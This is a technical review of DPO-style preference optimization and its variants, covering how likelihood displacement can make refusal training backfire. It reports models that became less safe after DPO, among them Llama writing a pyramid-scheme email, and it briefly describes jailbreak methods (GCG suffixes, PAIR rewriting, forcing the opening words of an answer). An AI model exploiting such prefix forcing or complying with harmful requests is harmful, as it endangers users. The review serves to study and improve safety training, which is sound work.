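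Raising the combined probability of safe answers guarantees a limit on the probability of harmful ones, which ranking does not. If all the safe answers to a prompt have a combined probability of 99%, all the harmful ones together have at most 1%, including those that nobody collected.

### Where the guarantee goes missing

Guo, Li and Chen (2025), in *Proximalized Preference Optimization for Diverse Feedback Types*, call this gap "likelihood underdetermination" and trace it to the way DPO uses limited data. They start from an ideal DPO loss, averaged over every pair of answers that annotators might have compared, and prove that it has the same gradient as

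−β × average of s(y) × log π(y | x) + ½ × average of KL(½ ‖ σ(r̂(y₁) − r̂(y₂)))

The score s(y) is the chance that y beats a randomly drawn answer, minus ½. An answer that wins 80% of its comparisons has a score of 0.3, so the first term pushes its log-probability up, whatever happens to other answers. The second term measures how far the policy's predicted preference between two answers is from 50%, regardless of which answer people preferred. Averaged over all pairs, it is zero only if every answer has the same implicit reward, which means the policy equals the reference model.

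Ordinary DPO computes both terms from the labelled pairs alone. The second term then holds only the gap between the two labelled answers in check, and the pair can drift up or down together. Guo and colleagues show that computing this term over all answers removes the freedom. If the term has enough weight, the best policy satisfies three conditions for some constant C:

- π / π_ref = C for every answer without a label
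- π / π_ref > C for answers that people preferred on balance
- π / π_ref < C for answers that people dispreferred on balance

With one labelled pair per prompt, the preferred answer must gain probability. The ratios of trained to reference probability average to one when weighted by the reference model's probabilities, so the highest ratio, which belongs to the preferred answer, must be above one. If the reference model gave all three answers in the earlier example the same probability, the conditions also rule out Policy B, which gave 1% to the safe answer and 99% to a harmful answer missing from the data. Like the proofs about ranking, this proof assumes that the model can set each answer's probability freely.

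Nobody can sum over all possible answers, so Guo and colleagues treat all the unlabelled ones as a single combined answer, whose probability is one minus the labelled answers' total. For preference pairs, their method, PRO, amounts to DPO with extra comparisons in which each labelled answer ties with the combined one. These ties give the reward scale a zero point, as the imaginary borderline answer does for the cost scale in Safe RLHF.

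They tested PRO on the 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model with HH-RLHF. DeepSeek-V3 compared the model's answers with the dataset's preferred answers for helpfulness, harmlessness and conciseness. At β = 0.1, DPO's answers grew much longer during training and its win rate dropped sharply, while PRO's length and win rate stayed roughly level. DeepSeek-V3 gave one verdict covering all three criteria, so the result doesn't show how much of the difference was due to harmlessness.

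### Adding imitation to DPO

A simpler remedy adds the ordinary loss for imitating the preferred answer:

loss = DPO loss − α log π(y_w | x)

The loss now rises if both probabilities fall together. But α is hard to choose, as Cho, Oh and colleagues (2025) point out in *Rethinking DPO*. The strength of the push on the preferred answer is β × σ(r̂(y_l) − r̂(y_w)) + α. With the common settings β = 0.1 and α = 1, DPO contributes 0.05 at the start of training, a twentieth of what imitation contributes. At a margin of 4, DPO contributes 0.0018, less than a five-hundredth of what imitation does. The combined method is then mostly imitation, plus a weak push against the dispreferred answer.

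To see the long-run effect of each loss, Cho and colleagues trained a half-billion-parameter Qwen model for 100 passes over 1% of UltraFeedback. Under DPO, both the preferred and rejected answers became less likely. With the imitation term, the preferred answer's probability climbed towards 100%, and the policy moved far from the reference model. For an open-ended request, that means the model memorises one wording. Training so long on so little data exaggerates the effect, but a smaller α isn't a simple fix, because values of 0.01 and 0.1 left DPO's original problem in place in their plots of the loss.

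### Penalising only a fall

DPO-Positive, which Arka Pal and colleagues introduced in 2024, acts only when the preferred answer drops below its reference probability:

loss = −log σ(r̂(y_w) − r̂(y_l) − λ × max(0, −r̂(y_w)))

If the preferred answer's implicit reward has fallen to −1 and the dispreferred one's to −5, the margin is 4 and the DPO loss is only 0.02. With λ = 5, the penalty subtracts 5 from the margin, leaving −1, and the loss rises to 1.31. Pal and colleagues set λ between 5 and 500, according to *Understanding the Logic of Direct Preference Alignment through Logic* (2024).

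But the penalty is in the same expression as the margin, so a wider margin can offset it. If the dispreferred answer's reward drops to −10, the loss returns to 0.02, although the preferred answer is no more likely than before. Cho and colleagues make this objection and illustrate it with a toy model that had four possible answers to each prompt. In that model, DPO-Positive kept the preferred answers from losing probability, but it barely raised the preferred answer for one prompt, and for some prompts answers outside the data gained probability.

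Other anchors avoid this because they are separate from the margin. *Hallucination Reduction for LLM-Based Audio Understanding via Multimodal Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) adds the term −log σ(r̂(y_w) − δ), with δ = 0. This term mirrors negative preference optimization, and the weight with which it raises the preferred answer falls from 0.5 at a reward of 0 to 0.12 at a reward of 2. It therefore keeps raising the answer for a while after DPO-Positive would have stopped, but not indefinitely as imitation does.

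Cho and colleagues' own method, Bounded DPO, changes the other side of the comparison. It replaces the dispreferred answer's probability with a mixture:

π_mix(y_l | x) = λ × π(y_l | x) + (1 − λ) × π_ref(y_l | x)

With λ = 0.5, the mixture can't fall below half the reference probability, however rare the dispreferred answer becomes. Driving that answer towards zero can therefore lower the loss only so far, and any further reduction has to come from the preferred answer. It also follows that the preferred answer keeps at least half its reference probability as long as the loss never rises above its starting value. The proof covers a single pair per prompt.

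The table compares the four losses on IFEval, a test of following precise instructions, and GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

| Training | IFEval, 0.5B model | IFEval, 7B model | GSM8K, 0.5B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 25.25 | 72.73 | 27.45 |
| DPO with imitation | 25.95 | 73.53 | 26.91 |
| DPO-Positive | 26.46 | 72.46 | 29.04 |
| Bounded DPO | 27.15 | 74.28 | 29.95 |

The differences are small, each figure comes from one training run, and neither test measures harm. These floors may also help less in safety training, because guaranteeing a refusal at least half its reference probability, or even all of it, does little if the reference model almost never refuses.

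### Protecting the dispreferred answer's words

Afanasyev and Iov (2026), in *SLIME*, go further and protect parts of the dispreferred answer as well. Their loss has three terms and no reference model:

anchor = −0.1 × p_w

floor = 0.1 × average over the tokens t of y_l of [softplus(−log π(t) − 1.25)]^2.5

margin term = max(0, 1.5 − Δ) × σ(−2.5 × (Δ − 1))

Here p_w is the preferred answer's average log-probability per token, and Δ is that average minus the dispreferred answer's. Softplus, log(1 + exp(z)), is a smooth version of max(0, z). The margin term falls from 1.39 at Δ = 0 to 0.25 at Δ = 1 and reaches zero at Δ = 1.5, when the preferred answer's tokens are typically about 4.5 times as probable as the dispreferred answer's. Unlike DPO, the method stops widening the gap at that point.

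The floor is unusual. Before the factor of 0.1, a token in the dispreferred answer with a probability of 0.5 adds 0.14 to the average, one with a probability of 0.1 adds 2.1, and one with a probability of 0.01 adds 21. Afanasyev and Iov protect these tokens because a dispreferred answer is often fluent and partly right. It shares grammar, formatting and many reasoning steps with good answers, so a loss that lowers the probability of all its tokens can damage good answers too.

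That reasoning fits a clumsy answer to a harmless question better than it fits a recipe for poison. The floor applies to each token given the text before it, so once the model has begun a harmful answer, the floor helps keep a harmful continuation likely. A 200-token recipe would still be very improbable as a whole, but an attacker who can force the first few words might get the rest. SLIME's experiments didn't test this.

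The experiments used UltraFeedback and three models of three to four billion parameters. On MT-Bench, where a language model grades conversations out of 10, SLIME scored 5.49 to DPO's 4.92 with Llama, 5.93 to 5.30 with Qwen, and 6.15 to 5.15 with Gemma. On Arena-Hard, a set of difficult user requests, SLIME scored slightly higher than DPO with Qwen and Gemma, but lower with Llama, at 9.7 to 11.1.

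Removing the anchor lowered Gemma's MT-Bench score the most, from 6.15 to 5.21, which is close to DPO's score. The score was 5.74 without the floor and 5.80 or 5.90 without one of the two parts of the margin term. So the anchor seems to account for much of the gain in general quality, but these scores don't show whether it does the same for harmlessness.

### Balancing the two pushes

Balanced DPO, which was designed for safety and tested on it, challenges the idea that the safe answer always needs more support. In *Improving Safety Alignment via Balanced Direct Preference Optimization*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) suspected that models overfit to whichever answer in a pair they already understand better. They measure understanding by mutual information, I, which is the model's average uncertainty about the next token of an answer without the prompt, minus its average uncertainty with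 it. A large I means that the prompt makes the answer much easier to predict.

They computed I for 20,000 pairs from PKU-SafeRLHF, half with safe prompts and half with unsafe ones, then split them into balanced and imbalanced halves. DPO on the imbalanced half produced wider reward margins but less safe models. Mistral-7B trained on the balanced half scored 1.3 points higher for safety on StrongReject, a set of harmful requests, and 4 points higher on the unsafe prompts of XSTest. These gaps are modest, but they are evidence against the claim that a wider margin means less harm.

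Balanced DPO multiplies the two implicit rewards in the DPO loss by separate weights:

λ_w = 2 I_l^α / (I_w^α + I_l^α) and λ_l = 2 I_w^α / (I_w^α + I_l^α), with α = 1.5

I_w and I_l are the values for the preferred and dispreferred answers. If they are equal, both weights are 1 and the method is ordinary DPO. If I_w is twice I_l, the upward push on the preferred answer falls to 0.52 times its usual strength, and the downward push on the dispreferred answer rises to 1.48 times. A further factor keeps the overall size of each training step the same as in DPO.

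On unsafe prompts, the safe answer tended to be the better understood one, perhaps because cautious replies resemble each other. For those pairs, Balanced DPO puts less weight on raising the safe answer's reward and more on lowering the harmful one's. With weights of 0.52 and 1.48, lowering both rewards by 1 widens the weighted margin by 0.96 and so reduces the loss, whereas the same change leaves the DPO loss unchanged.

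It still gave the best safety results in the comparison. The table shows the share of harmful prompts that got a safe response, as judged by Qwen3-14B. GCG appends a computer-generated string to the prompt, and PAIR uses another language model to rewrite the prompt repeatedly, here up to 20 times.

| Model | Training | StrongReject | XSTest | GCG | PAIR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-7B | None | 80.5% | 82.5% | 97.4% | 58% |
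| | DPO | 84.0% | 81.5% | 93.5% | 76% |
| | SafeDPO | 86.5% | 80.5% | 90.9% | 68% |
| | Balanced DPO | 92.0% | 84.5% | 98.6% | 80% |
| Mistral-7B | None | 47.1% | 75.0% | 77.0% | 32% |
| | DPO | 70.3% | 79.0% | 65.3% | 72% |
| | SafeDPO | 72.2% | 81.5% | 46.7% | 78% |
| | Balanced DPO | 73.5% | 82.5% | 81.8% | 80% |
| Vicuna-7B | None | 67.5% | 80.5% | 75.4% | 44% |
| | DPO | 78.9% | 82.0% | 90.5% | 56% |
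| | SafeDPO | 80.5% | 85.5% | 79.2% | 52% |
| | Balanced DPO | 85.6% | 87.5% | 90.9% | 58% |

Some of the leads rest on few prompts. The PAIR test had 50, so a four-point difference is two prompts, and the GCG test had 25. The researchers also used Qwen's StrongReject scores to examine the choice of α, which may inflate the method's result there. In the same setting, the new weights alone raised DPO's score from 84.0% to 85.3%, the step-size factor alone raised it to 86.6%, and the two together raised it to 92.0%. The XSTest figures cover only unsafe prompts, so they don't show whether the model also refused harmless prompts more often.

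Zhao and colleagues included one method that raises the preferred answer directly, contrastive preference optimization (CPO), which combines a ranking loss with imitation and drops the reference model. It was less safe than DPO in 11 of the 12 comparisons, and Vicuna trained with it resisted only 16.8% of the GCG attacks. The missing reference model may partly explain this, since SimPO, which also lacks one and has no imitation term, often trailed DPO too. Still, an imitation term doesn't make a ranking loss safe by itself.

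### Training on safe answers alone

The extreme version of the position is to discard the dispreferred answers and train the model only to imitate safe ones. In principle, this guarantees a limit on harmful answers. If all the example answers to a prompt are safe, and the policy's average imitation loss is within ε of the lowest possible value, then the total probability of harmful answers is at most 1 − exp(−ε). At ε = 0.05, the limit is 4.9%, and it covers every harmful answer, whether or not anyone has listed it. But ε adds up over the whole text, so an excess of 0.01 per token over 200 tokens makes it 2 and raises the limit to 86%. In practice, therefore, imitation also has to rely on generalisation.

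Raising the safe answer can generalise well to plain requests. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026), summarising work from 2023, says that making about 5% of the training examples refusals is often enough for a model to respond safely to about 95% of toxic prompts.

In *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2*, Menezes, Cardoso and Porto (2026) report three failed attempts to use DPO to make successive versions of a Brazilian Portuguese model with 1.7 billion parameters refuse harmful requests. In one attempt, they paired good refusals with the model's own harmful answers. The reward margin reached 1.03 and training accuracy was nearly 100%, but the model refused none of 16 new harmful requests.

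The refusals' average implicit reward was +0.85, which at β = 0.1 makes them roughly 5,000 times as likely as before, so likelihood displacement wasn't the cause. They had started from such a low probability that even this increase wasn't enough. DPO-Positive's penalty would not normally have applied, because it only acts on negative rewards. Menezes and colleagues point out that the margin compares two fixed texts, while a model's behaviour depends on the first words it generates when it writes freely.

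Imitation worked when they trained the newer version on 1,539 refusals, 280 helpful replies to harmless requests and 1,700 general examples. Its refusal rate on 218 harmful requests rose from 1–3% to 97.2%, and it declined 9.2% of harmless ones. This wasn't a matched comparison, since the DPO attempt with the model's own answers used the earlier version and different data. A longer or stronger DPO run might have succeeded. But imitation directly trained the model to make the refusal more probable, while DPO's training signal weakened once the ratio of the refusal's probability to the rejected answer's had risen enough.

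A theoretical argument also suggests that dispreferred answers add little. In *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025) prove that when the preferred answers are fixed and the dispreferred ones are fresh samples from the policy, DPO with a small β is nearly the same as imitation with a mild KL penalty. Because probabilities must add up to one, pushing every answer down in proportion to how often the policy produces it has no net effect, which leaves only the push on the preferred answers.

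Their experiments with an eight-billion-parameter Llama model fit the theory. On AlpacaEval 2, a test of general answer quality, the model scored 12.7 before training, 35.8 after imitation and 37.6 after this form of DPO. In ordinary DPO, the score ranged only from 33.6 to 36.5 when the quality of the dispreferred answers varied, but from 25.8 to 36.5 when the quality of the preferred answers did.

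For harmlessness, the argument has a gap because the pushes cancel only if the dispreferred answers are a random sample of what the policy writes. If a developer selects the harmful samples, training pushes those down, and the pushes no longer cancel. Pan and colleagues used general benchmarks, where the model learns little from a dispreferred answer that is only slightly worse. A safety dataset marks a boundary between safe and harmful answers that the model may not learn from the preferred answers alone.

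Imitation doesn't provide information about which nearby answers are wrong. Hamdan and Yuret (2025), in *How much do LLMs learn from negative examples?*, isolated the effect of this information using school science questions. They trained one copy of Mistral-7B on correct answers and another on wrong ones, then chose the option with the largest difference between the two copies' log-probabilities. Training on correct answers alone raised accuracy from 60.0% to 66.3%, and using both copies raised it to 81.2%.

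Training on correct answers made those answers more likely but barely lowered the probability of plausible wrong ones. The copy trained on wrong answers sharply separated correct answers from wrong ones, and it learned most from wrong answers that were close to right. Doubling its examples from 64 to 128 added nearly 15 points. A pair of models like this can choose between listed options but can't easily write text, so the result may not fully carry over to open-ended answers.

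In safety training, a near miss might be a reply that opens with a warning and then gives the harmful instructions. Training a model only to imitate refusals never marks such a reply as wrong. The *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026), which describes a language model trained with over 100,000 preference pairs, credits the contrast between preferred and dispreferred answers with teaching the model which categories of request to refuse. Imitation's weak results against hand-written adversarial prompts, described above, also suggest that this contrast helps.

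Training a model to imitate the safe answer is more stable because the imitation loss can't fall below zero and doesn't push any answer's probability down without limit. Guo and colleagues happened to test both extremes when they labelled each answer in HH-RLHF as good or bad, then discarded 99% of either the bad answers or the good ones. At PRO's initial setting, the model trained almost entirely on good answers won 48.9% of comparisons. The one trained almost entirely on bad answers won 5.6% and produced repetitive, meaningless text.

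Strengthening the term that holds the policy near the reference model improved the first model only to 50.6%. The second reached 57.2%, above the 53.4% from the full dataset. Models could learn more from the bad answers, but only when something else kept their language intact.

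## Where the probability goes when the margin grows

When training widens the gap between a safe answer and a harmful one, other answers can gain probability. Whether training must also directly raise the safe answer's probability depends on which answers those are.

In an invented example, a prompt asks for something dangerous and has only three possible answers: refusal A, refusal B, and an answer that complies. Annotators find A more polite than B, and DPO trains the model on that pair. The table shows the starting model and two policies that training could produce.

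| | Before training | Probability moves to compliance | Probability moves to refusal A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal A | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.87 |
| Refusal B | 0.30 | 0.01 | 0.03 |
| Compliance | 0.10 | 0.69 | 0.10 |

Both trained policies make A 30 times as likely as B, up from twice as likely. With β = 0.1, the DPO loss falls from 0.69 to 0.57 for both. But in the middle column, training that compared only refusals has made the harmful answer the most likely of the three.

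Defenders of ranking could fairly object that the data include no comparisons between refusal and compliance, which their proofs require. How much this gap matters depends on which of these policies real training tends to reach.

### Preferring "No" and getting "Yes"

In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) began with a minimal case. They gave a model a statement and asked it to answer in one word whether it would say something like that. After training the model to imitate one-word answers, they ran DPO on a single prompt with one preferred and one dispreferred word, and repeated this with up to ten different prompts. Because each run used one prompt and one-word answers, neither conflicting examples nor long answers could explain a fall in the preferred word's probability.

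The preferred word lost probability at some point in every test. The table shows the largest average fall between any two training steps.

| Model | Preferred over dispreferred | Preferred word's probability | Words that gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | Yes over No | 96% → 27% | other forms of "yes" |
| OLMo-1B | No over Never | 85% → 1% | other forms of "no", but also "Yes" |
| Gemma-2B | No over Never | 65% → 44% | other forms of "no", but also "yes" and "Yeah" |
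| Llama-3-8B | Yes over No | 99% → 3% | other forms of "yes" |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure over Yes | 98% → 39% | other forms of "sure", but also "Maybe", "No" and "Never" |

When the two words had opposite meanings, the probability moved to other spellings of the preferred word, which Razin and colleagues call benign displacement. When the words had similar meanings, some of the probability moved to words with the opposite meaning, which they call catastrophic displacement.

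The catastrophic shifts were often brief. In OLMo, "Yes" had gained about 40 percentage points after five training steps, but by step 25 lower-case "no" had gained 90 points. By step 100, the preferred word was among those that gained the most probability in every counted run that trained Gemma to prefer "No" over "Never" or Llama to prefer "Sure" over "Yes". These tests show that probability can easily move to an opposite answer, but not that it stays there.

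### Refusal training that reduced refusals

The same researchers then tried to make two chat models refuse more unsafe requests. They used about 370 training prompts from SORRY-Bench, a set of such requests, and sampled two answers per prompt from each model. A judge model labelled every answer as a refusal or not. The researchers ranked refusals above non-refusals, and used a general reward model to rank two answers with the same label. The models were already fairly safe, so both answers were refusals for over 70% of the prompts.

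After one pass of DPO, Llama-3-8B-Instruct's refusal rate on the training prompts dropped from 74.4% to 33.4%, and Gemma-2B-IT's from 80.5% to 54.8%. The rates dropped by similar amounts on held-out prompts. One prompt asked for an email recruiting retired women into a pyramid scheme. Before training, Llama produced two short refusals that differed only in wording, but after training it wrote the email.

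The effect in the invented example also occurred in real models. The researchers did not try to preserve helpfulness, so a trade-off between safety and helpfulness can't explain the lower refusal rate. Training only on pairs of two refusals, or only on pairs of two non-refusals, lowered the refusal rate about as much as training on the full dataset.

The drop was this large partly because Razin and colleagues used the highest learning rate at which training was stable. A lower rate might have done less damage, and they don't claim that DPO always has this effect. In the Balanced DPO experiments described above, ordinary DPO on PKU-SafeRLHF increased the share of safe responses to StrongReject for all three models. The risk seems to depend heavily on which pairs are used for training.

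### Why similar answers fall together

The DPO loss permits the harmful outcome in the invented example, but it doesn't by itself push training towards it. A language model turns a score for each option into probabilities. If training could adjust the three answers' scores independently, DPO would raise A's score, lower B's by the same amount and leave compliance's unchanged. By the time A was 30 times as likely as B, A would have a probability of 93% and compliance 4%. Training can go wrong because the scores depend on shared parameters, so they can't be adjusted independently.

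Let g_w be the direction in which a change of parameters raises the preferred answer's log-probability fastest, and g_l the same for the dispreferred answer. A DPO step moves the parameters along g_w − g_l. For a small step, and leaving out a common factor, the effects are

change in log π(y_w | x) = ‖g_w‖² − g_w · g_l

change in log π(y_l | x) = g_w · g_l − ‖g_l‖²

The product g_w · g_l is large when the same parameter changes raise both answers. Suppose g_w has length 1 and g_l has length 2. If the two directions are unrelated, the product is 0, the preferred answer's log-probability rises by 1, and the other's falls by 4. If they are similar enough for the product to be 1.6, the changes are −0.6 and −2.4. The two pushes partly cancel, and both answers become less likely. The margin still widens by 1.8, and the lost probability goes to other answers. *Stable Preference Optimization* (2025)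 likewise concludes that the similarity of the two gradients determines the direction of each change, and the answers' starting probabilities determine its size.

Razin and colleagues look at how a model chooses a word to see which answers gain probability. At each step, the model summarises the text so far in a list of numbers called the hidden state. Each token has its own list, and its score is the dot product of that list and the hidden state. Training a model to prefer "No" to "Never" moves the hidden state in the direction of the "No" list minus the "Never" list, which raises the score of every token whose list points the same way.

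Suppose, with invented numbers, that the vector for "No" is (1, 0), "Never" is (2, −1) and "Yes" is (−1, 0.5). Training the model to prefer "No" to "Never" moves it along the difference between them, (−1, 1). A step in that direction changes the score of "No" by −1, "Never" by −3 and "Yes" by +1.5. Because "Never" acts here as a stronger "No", favouring "No" over it moves the model towards agreement. In Gemma-2B, the part of the real difference at right angles to "No" was about 20 times as long as the part along it, so very little of the training signal was about saying "No".

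Razin and colleagues also prove that, when a model trains on a single pair of one-word answers, the preferred word can't lose probability if the hidden state stays fixed and training changes only the list of numbers for each word. Any loss comes from changes to the hidden state, which the model uses to score every possible next word.

A second mechanism, the squeezing effect, arises when training lowers the probability of something already unlikely. Lowering one token's log-probability raises the scores of the others in proportion to their current probabilities, so the most likely token gains most. If three tokens have probabilities of 70%, 29% and 1%, a training step of size 1 that lowers the rarest token's log-probability changes them to 78%, 22% and 0.2%. The middle token loses a quarter of its probability although training never targeted it. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025)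 links this effect to models that get stuck repeating common phrases.

*Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) treats squeezing and likelihood displacement as the same phenomenon, but they imply different effects on safety. Squeezing favours whatever the model already tends to write, which for the two chat models was a refusal, so it should have made refusals more common. Refusals became rarer instead, so the similarity of the paired answers seems the better explanation for those models.

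### A score that predicts the fall

Razin and colleagues turned their analysis into a measure of similarity, the centered hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score:

CHES = H_w · H_l − ‖H_w‖²

H_w is the sum of the hidden states at every token of the preferred answer, and H_l is the sum for the dispreferred one. The formula takes the expression for the preferred answer's change, reverses its sign, and replaces gradients with hidden states, so a higher score predicts a larger fall in that answer's probability. It simplifies an exact expression in which each product of two hidden states has its own weight. The researchers set all the weights to one because they were mostly positive in the models they checked. Scoring a dataset takes a single pass through the model and no training.

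For the test, they ranked pairs from UltraFeedback by CHES score, took 512 pairs from each of five points in the ranking, from lowest to highest, and ran DPO on each group separately. Preferred answers lost more probability in groups with higher scores and gained probability in the lowest group. Two other measures of similarity failed to predict this: edit distance, which counts the changes needed to turn one text into the other, and a comparison of only the final hidden states.

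A long dispreferred answer pushes the score up, because hidden states mostly point in similar directions and so add many positive terms. For the refusal data, the researchers used a length-normalised version, which replaces the sums with averages. Pairs of two refusals or two non-refusals tended to score higher than pairs with one of each.

### What stopped the fall in refusals

The researchers compared three remedies: adding an imitation term to the DPO loss, keeping only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-normalised CHES scores, and replacing the pairs with human-labelled ones from SORRY-Bench. In those human-labelled pairs, a refusal is always preferred to a non-refusal, and the answers come from many different models. The table gives the average change in the preferred answers' log-probability.

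| Training | Gemma-2B-IT | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Refusal rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO on the model's own answers | −59.2 | −48.1 | fell sharply |
| With an imitation term | +20.2 | +28.6 | did not fall |
| Lowest-scoring 5% of pairs | −45.7 | −27.7 | rose more than with imitation |
| Human-labelled pairs | +54.6 | +24.9 | did not fall |

Filtering raised the refusal rate more than the imitation term did, even though imitation made the preferred refusals far more likely. With filtering, those refusals still lost nearly as much probability in Gemma as they had without it. Since refusals in general became more common, most of the lost probability must have gone to other refusals. This weakens the case for anchoring, because the probability of one particular safe answer is a poor guide to how often the model answers safely.

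*Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) describes a smaller experiment in which reworded versions of the preferred answer also became more likely after a single training step on one pair. This suggests that benign displacement might arise when training spreads a preference to paraphrases, which can then gain probability that the original wording loses.

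The comparison has limits. Five percent of the data is only about 18 pairs. Keeping up to 15% gave similar results, but refusals fell again beyond that, so the method discards most of the data a developer has collected. Training on the human-labelled pairs also used a learning rate one-fifth as high, which may account for some of its stability.

The results are also relevant to SafeDPO, the ranking method that drops pairs of two unsafe answers. It keeps pairs of two safe answers, and both of these can be refusals. If a dataset has many pairs of a safe and an unsafe answer, those pairs probably outweigh the pairs of refusals. But when the model being trained is already fairly safe and generates the answers itself, pairs of refusals may be the most common kind.

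The Portuguese model that Menezes and colleagues trained with DPO failed in a different way. Its refusals gained probability, but the harmful answers in the pairs were still about a sixth as likely as before training. This estimate comes from subtracting the margin from the refusals' reward, which gives the harmful answers a reward of about −0.18 at β = 0.1.

### Close rivals and distinct pairs

Razin and colleagues recommend training on clearly distinct pairs. This advice seems to contradict the reasoning behind hard preference sampling (HPS), which favours dispreferred answers that score almost as well as the best one. Hamdan and Yuret also found that a model learned most from wrong answers that were close to right.

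The two recommendations use different measures of closeness. HPS goes by a reward model's scores, so two answers are close if they are about equally good. CHES goes by the policy's hidden states, so two answers are close if the policy processes them in similar ways. Some invented pairs show how the measures can come apart:

| Pair | Reward | Representation |
|---|---|---|
| Two wordings of the same refusal | close | close |
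| A refusal and polite, well-organised harmful instructions | close, if the reward model values style | distinct |
| Correct first-aid advice and the same text with a fatal dose | far apart | close |
| A careful explanation and an abusive rant | far apart | distinct |

Both recommendations favour pairing a refusal with polished harmful instructions, because a reward model can easily misjudge that pair, while the policy represents the two answers differently enough for training to push them apart. Both can therefore hold, provided that the policy represents the hard rivals differently from the preferred answer. In practice it may often not do so, because answers to the same prompt with nearly equal scores are likely to resemble each other.

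The first-aid pair is harder to deal with because filtering by CHES would probably discard it, but a safe model has to learn the distinction between its two answers.

An experiment could separate the effects of reward gap and CHES score. For the same unsafe prompts, researchers would build four groups of pairs, with a small or large reward gap and a low or high CHES score, and match the groups for size and answer length. They would train a copy of the model on each group at the same learning rate, then count harmful answers to new prompts. If similar representations cause the damage, both groups with high CHES scores should produce many harmful answers, whatever their reward gap. If pairs with close rewards are more useful for training, then among the pairs with low CHES scores, those with a small reward gap should lead to fewer harmful answers than those with a large one.

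The experiment would also need a control group of pairs chosen at random from those with one refusal and one harmful answer. In the SORRY-Bench data, pairs with low CHES scores were usually of this kind. The filter may have worked largely by selecting them, which a developer could do with safety labels alone.

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment*, object that filtering wastes information. They use a third measure of closeness, counting a pair as noisy if the reference model gives its two answers similar likelihoods. Their method, ComPO, trains on the clear pairs in the usual way. For the noisy pairs, it makes many small random changes to the model, checks whether each one raises the preferred answer's likelihood and lowers the other's, and combines these yes-or-no results into a direction for the next step.

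ComPO's check rules out any change that lowers the probability of both answers, even if the change widens the margin. The practical version also alters only the output layer, which holds a list of numbers for each token. Training that layer alone can't cause displacement in Razin and colleagues' one-word case. ComPO improved win rates for models from five families, but win rates measure general quality rather than harmlessness specifically. The check covers only the two answers in the pair, so a third, harmful answer could still become more likely.

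### Changing the penalty

Other researchers look for the fault in the loss. DPO's KL penalty is the reference model's average of f(t) = t log t, where t is an answer's probability divided by its reference probability. Other choices of f give other penalties, and the DPO loss becomes

loss = −log σ(β f′(t_w) − β f′(t_l))

where f′ is the slope of f. Pipano, Sabach and colleagues (2026), in *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences*, prove that the same loss also follows from a flawed version of the RLHF objective, in which the penalty covers only the answers in the data. In that version, the penalty is smallest when each listed answer's ratio t sits at the lowest point of f. Suppose that some answer outside the data has a reward at least as high as the listed ones. The best policy then gives each listed answer, including the preferred one, no more than that lowest-point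 multiple of its reference probability.

The function t log t is lowest at t = 1/e, or about 0.37, so both answers in a pair can lose almost two-thirds of their probability in a solution that fits the DPO loss. Pipano and colleagues call f displacement-resistant if its lowest point is at t = 1 or above. Their method, SquaredPO, uses f(t) = (log t)² / 2, which is lowest at t = 1. It works like DPO with β divided by t, so the effective β doubles when an answer's probability halves.

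They acknowledge that the condition is necessary but not proved sufficient, and a calculation supports their caution. At β = 0.01, the value in their experiments, the SquaredPO margin is 0.23 when the preferred answer is at its reference probability and the dispreferred answer is at a tenth of its reference probability. If both probabilities then halve, the margin grows to 0.59 and the loss falls. The same change would not affect the DPO loss.

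SquaredPO may help mainly by ending training on each pair sooner. If the preferred answer's probability stays the same and the dispreferred answer's falls to 0.5% of its reference value, the SquaredPO margin is 10.6, and the pair has almost no further effect on training. The DPO margin is 0.05, so under DPO the pair still affects training nearly as much as it did at the start.

Pipano and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct to summarise Reddit posts and had GPT-4 compare the results with the starting model's summaries.

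| Passes over the data | DPO win rate | SquaredPO win rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51.8% | 50.8% |
| 2 | 45.0% | 50.6% |
| 4 | 34.7% | 51.0% |

Preferred summaries still lost probability under SquaredPO, but less than under DPO. Of the preferred summaries that became less likely in the first pass of DPO, 99.6% kept losing probability in each of the next three passes. With SquaredPO, only 4.2% did. SquaredPO clearly avoided the damage that long DPO training caused, but its win rate near 50% means it hardly improved the summaries. The experiment did not measure harm, and a safety developer needs a method that changes behaviour substantially without making harmful answers more likely.

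### Sampling fresh answers during training

DPO usually trains on a fixed set of pairs, so nothing corrects the model if a harmful answer outside the set becomes common. In online DPO, as *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes it, the current policy generates several answers to each prompt at every step. A reward model scores them, and the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring answers form the next pair.

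In the invented example, fresh sampling should detect the probability that has shifted to harmful answers. At the start, when the model complies 10% of the time, a set of eight samples has a 57% chance of including both a refusal and a harmful answer. Once compliance reaches 69%, that chance is 95%. If the reward model gives the harmful answer the lowest score, DPO directly lowers that answer's probability. Fresh sampling doesn't help if the reward model fails to detect the harm.

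Sampling from the model once, before training, is not enough, since Razin and colleagues did that and refusals still collapsed. Repeated sampling also has a weakness, because a safer model produces more pairs in which both answers are refusals. With two samples per prompt, such pairs make up 81% of the data when the model refuses 90% of the time, and 98% when it refuses 99% of the time. Training could then drift back towards compliance until harmful answers are common enough to appear in the samples again.

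According to *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning*, answers sampled from the current policy are less likely to be very improbable, so lowering their probability should cause less squeezing. The thesis also proposes making the dispreferred answers more likely before DPO begins, which for a safety dataset would mean first making the model more likely to write harmful answers. *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (2026) finds that sampling skewed towards already favoured answers makes the trained policy more concentrated, while more even sampling spreads its probability out. Concentration helps if the policy already favours refusals but hurts if it favours compliance.

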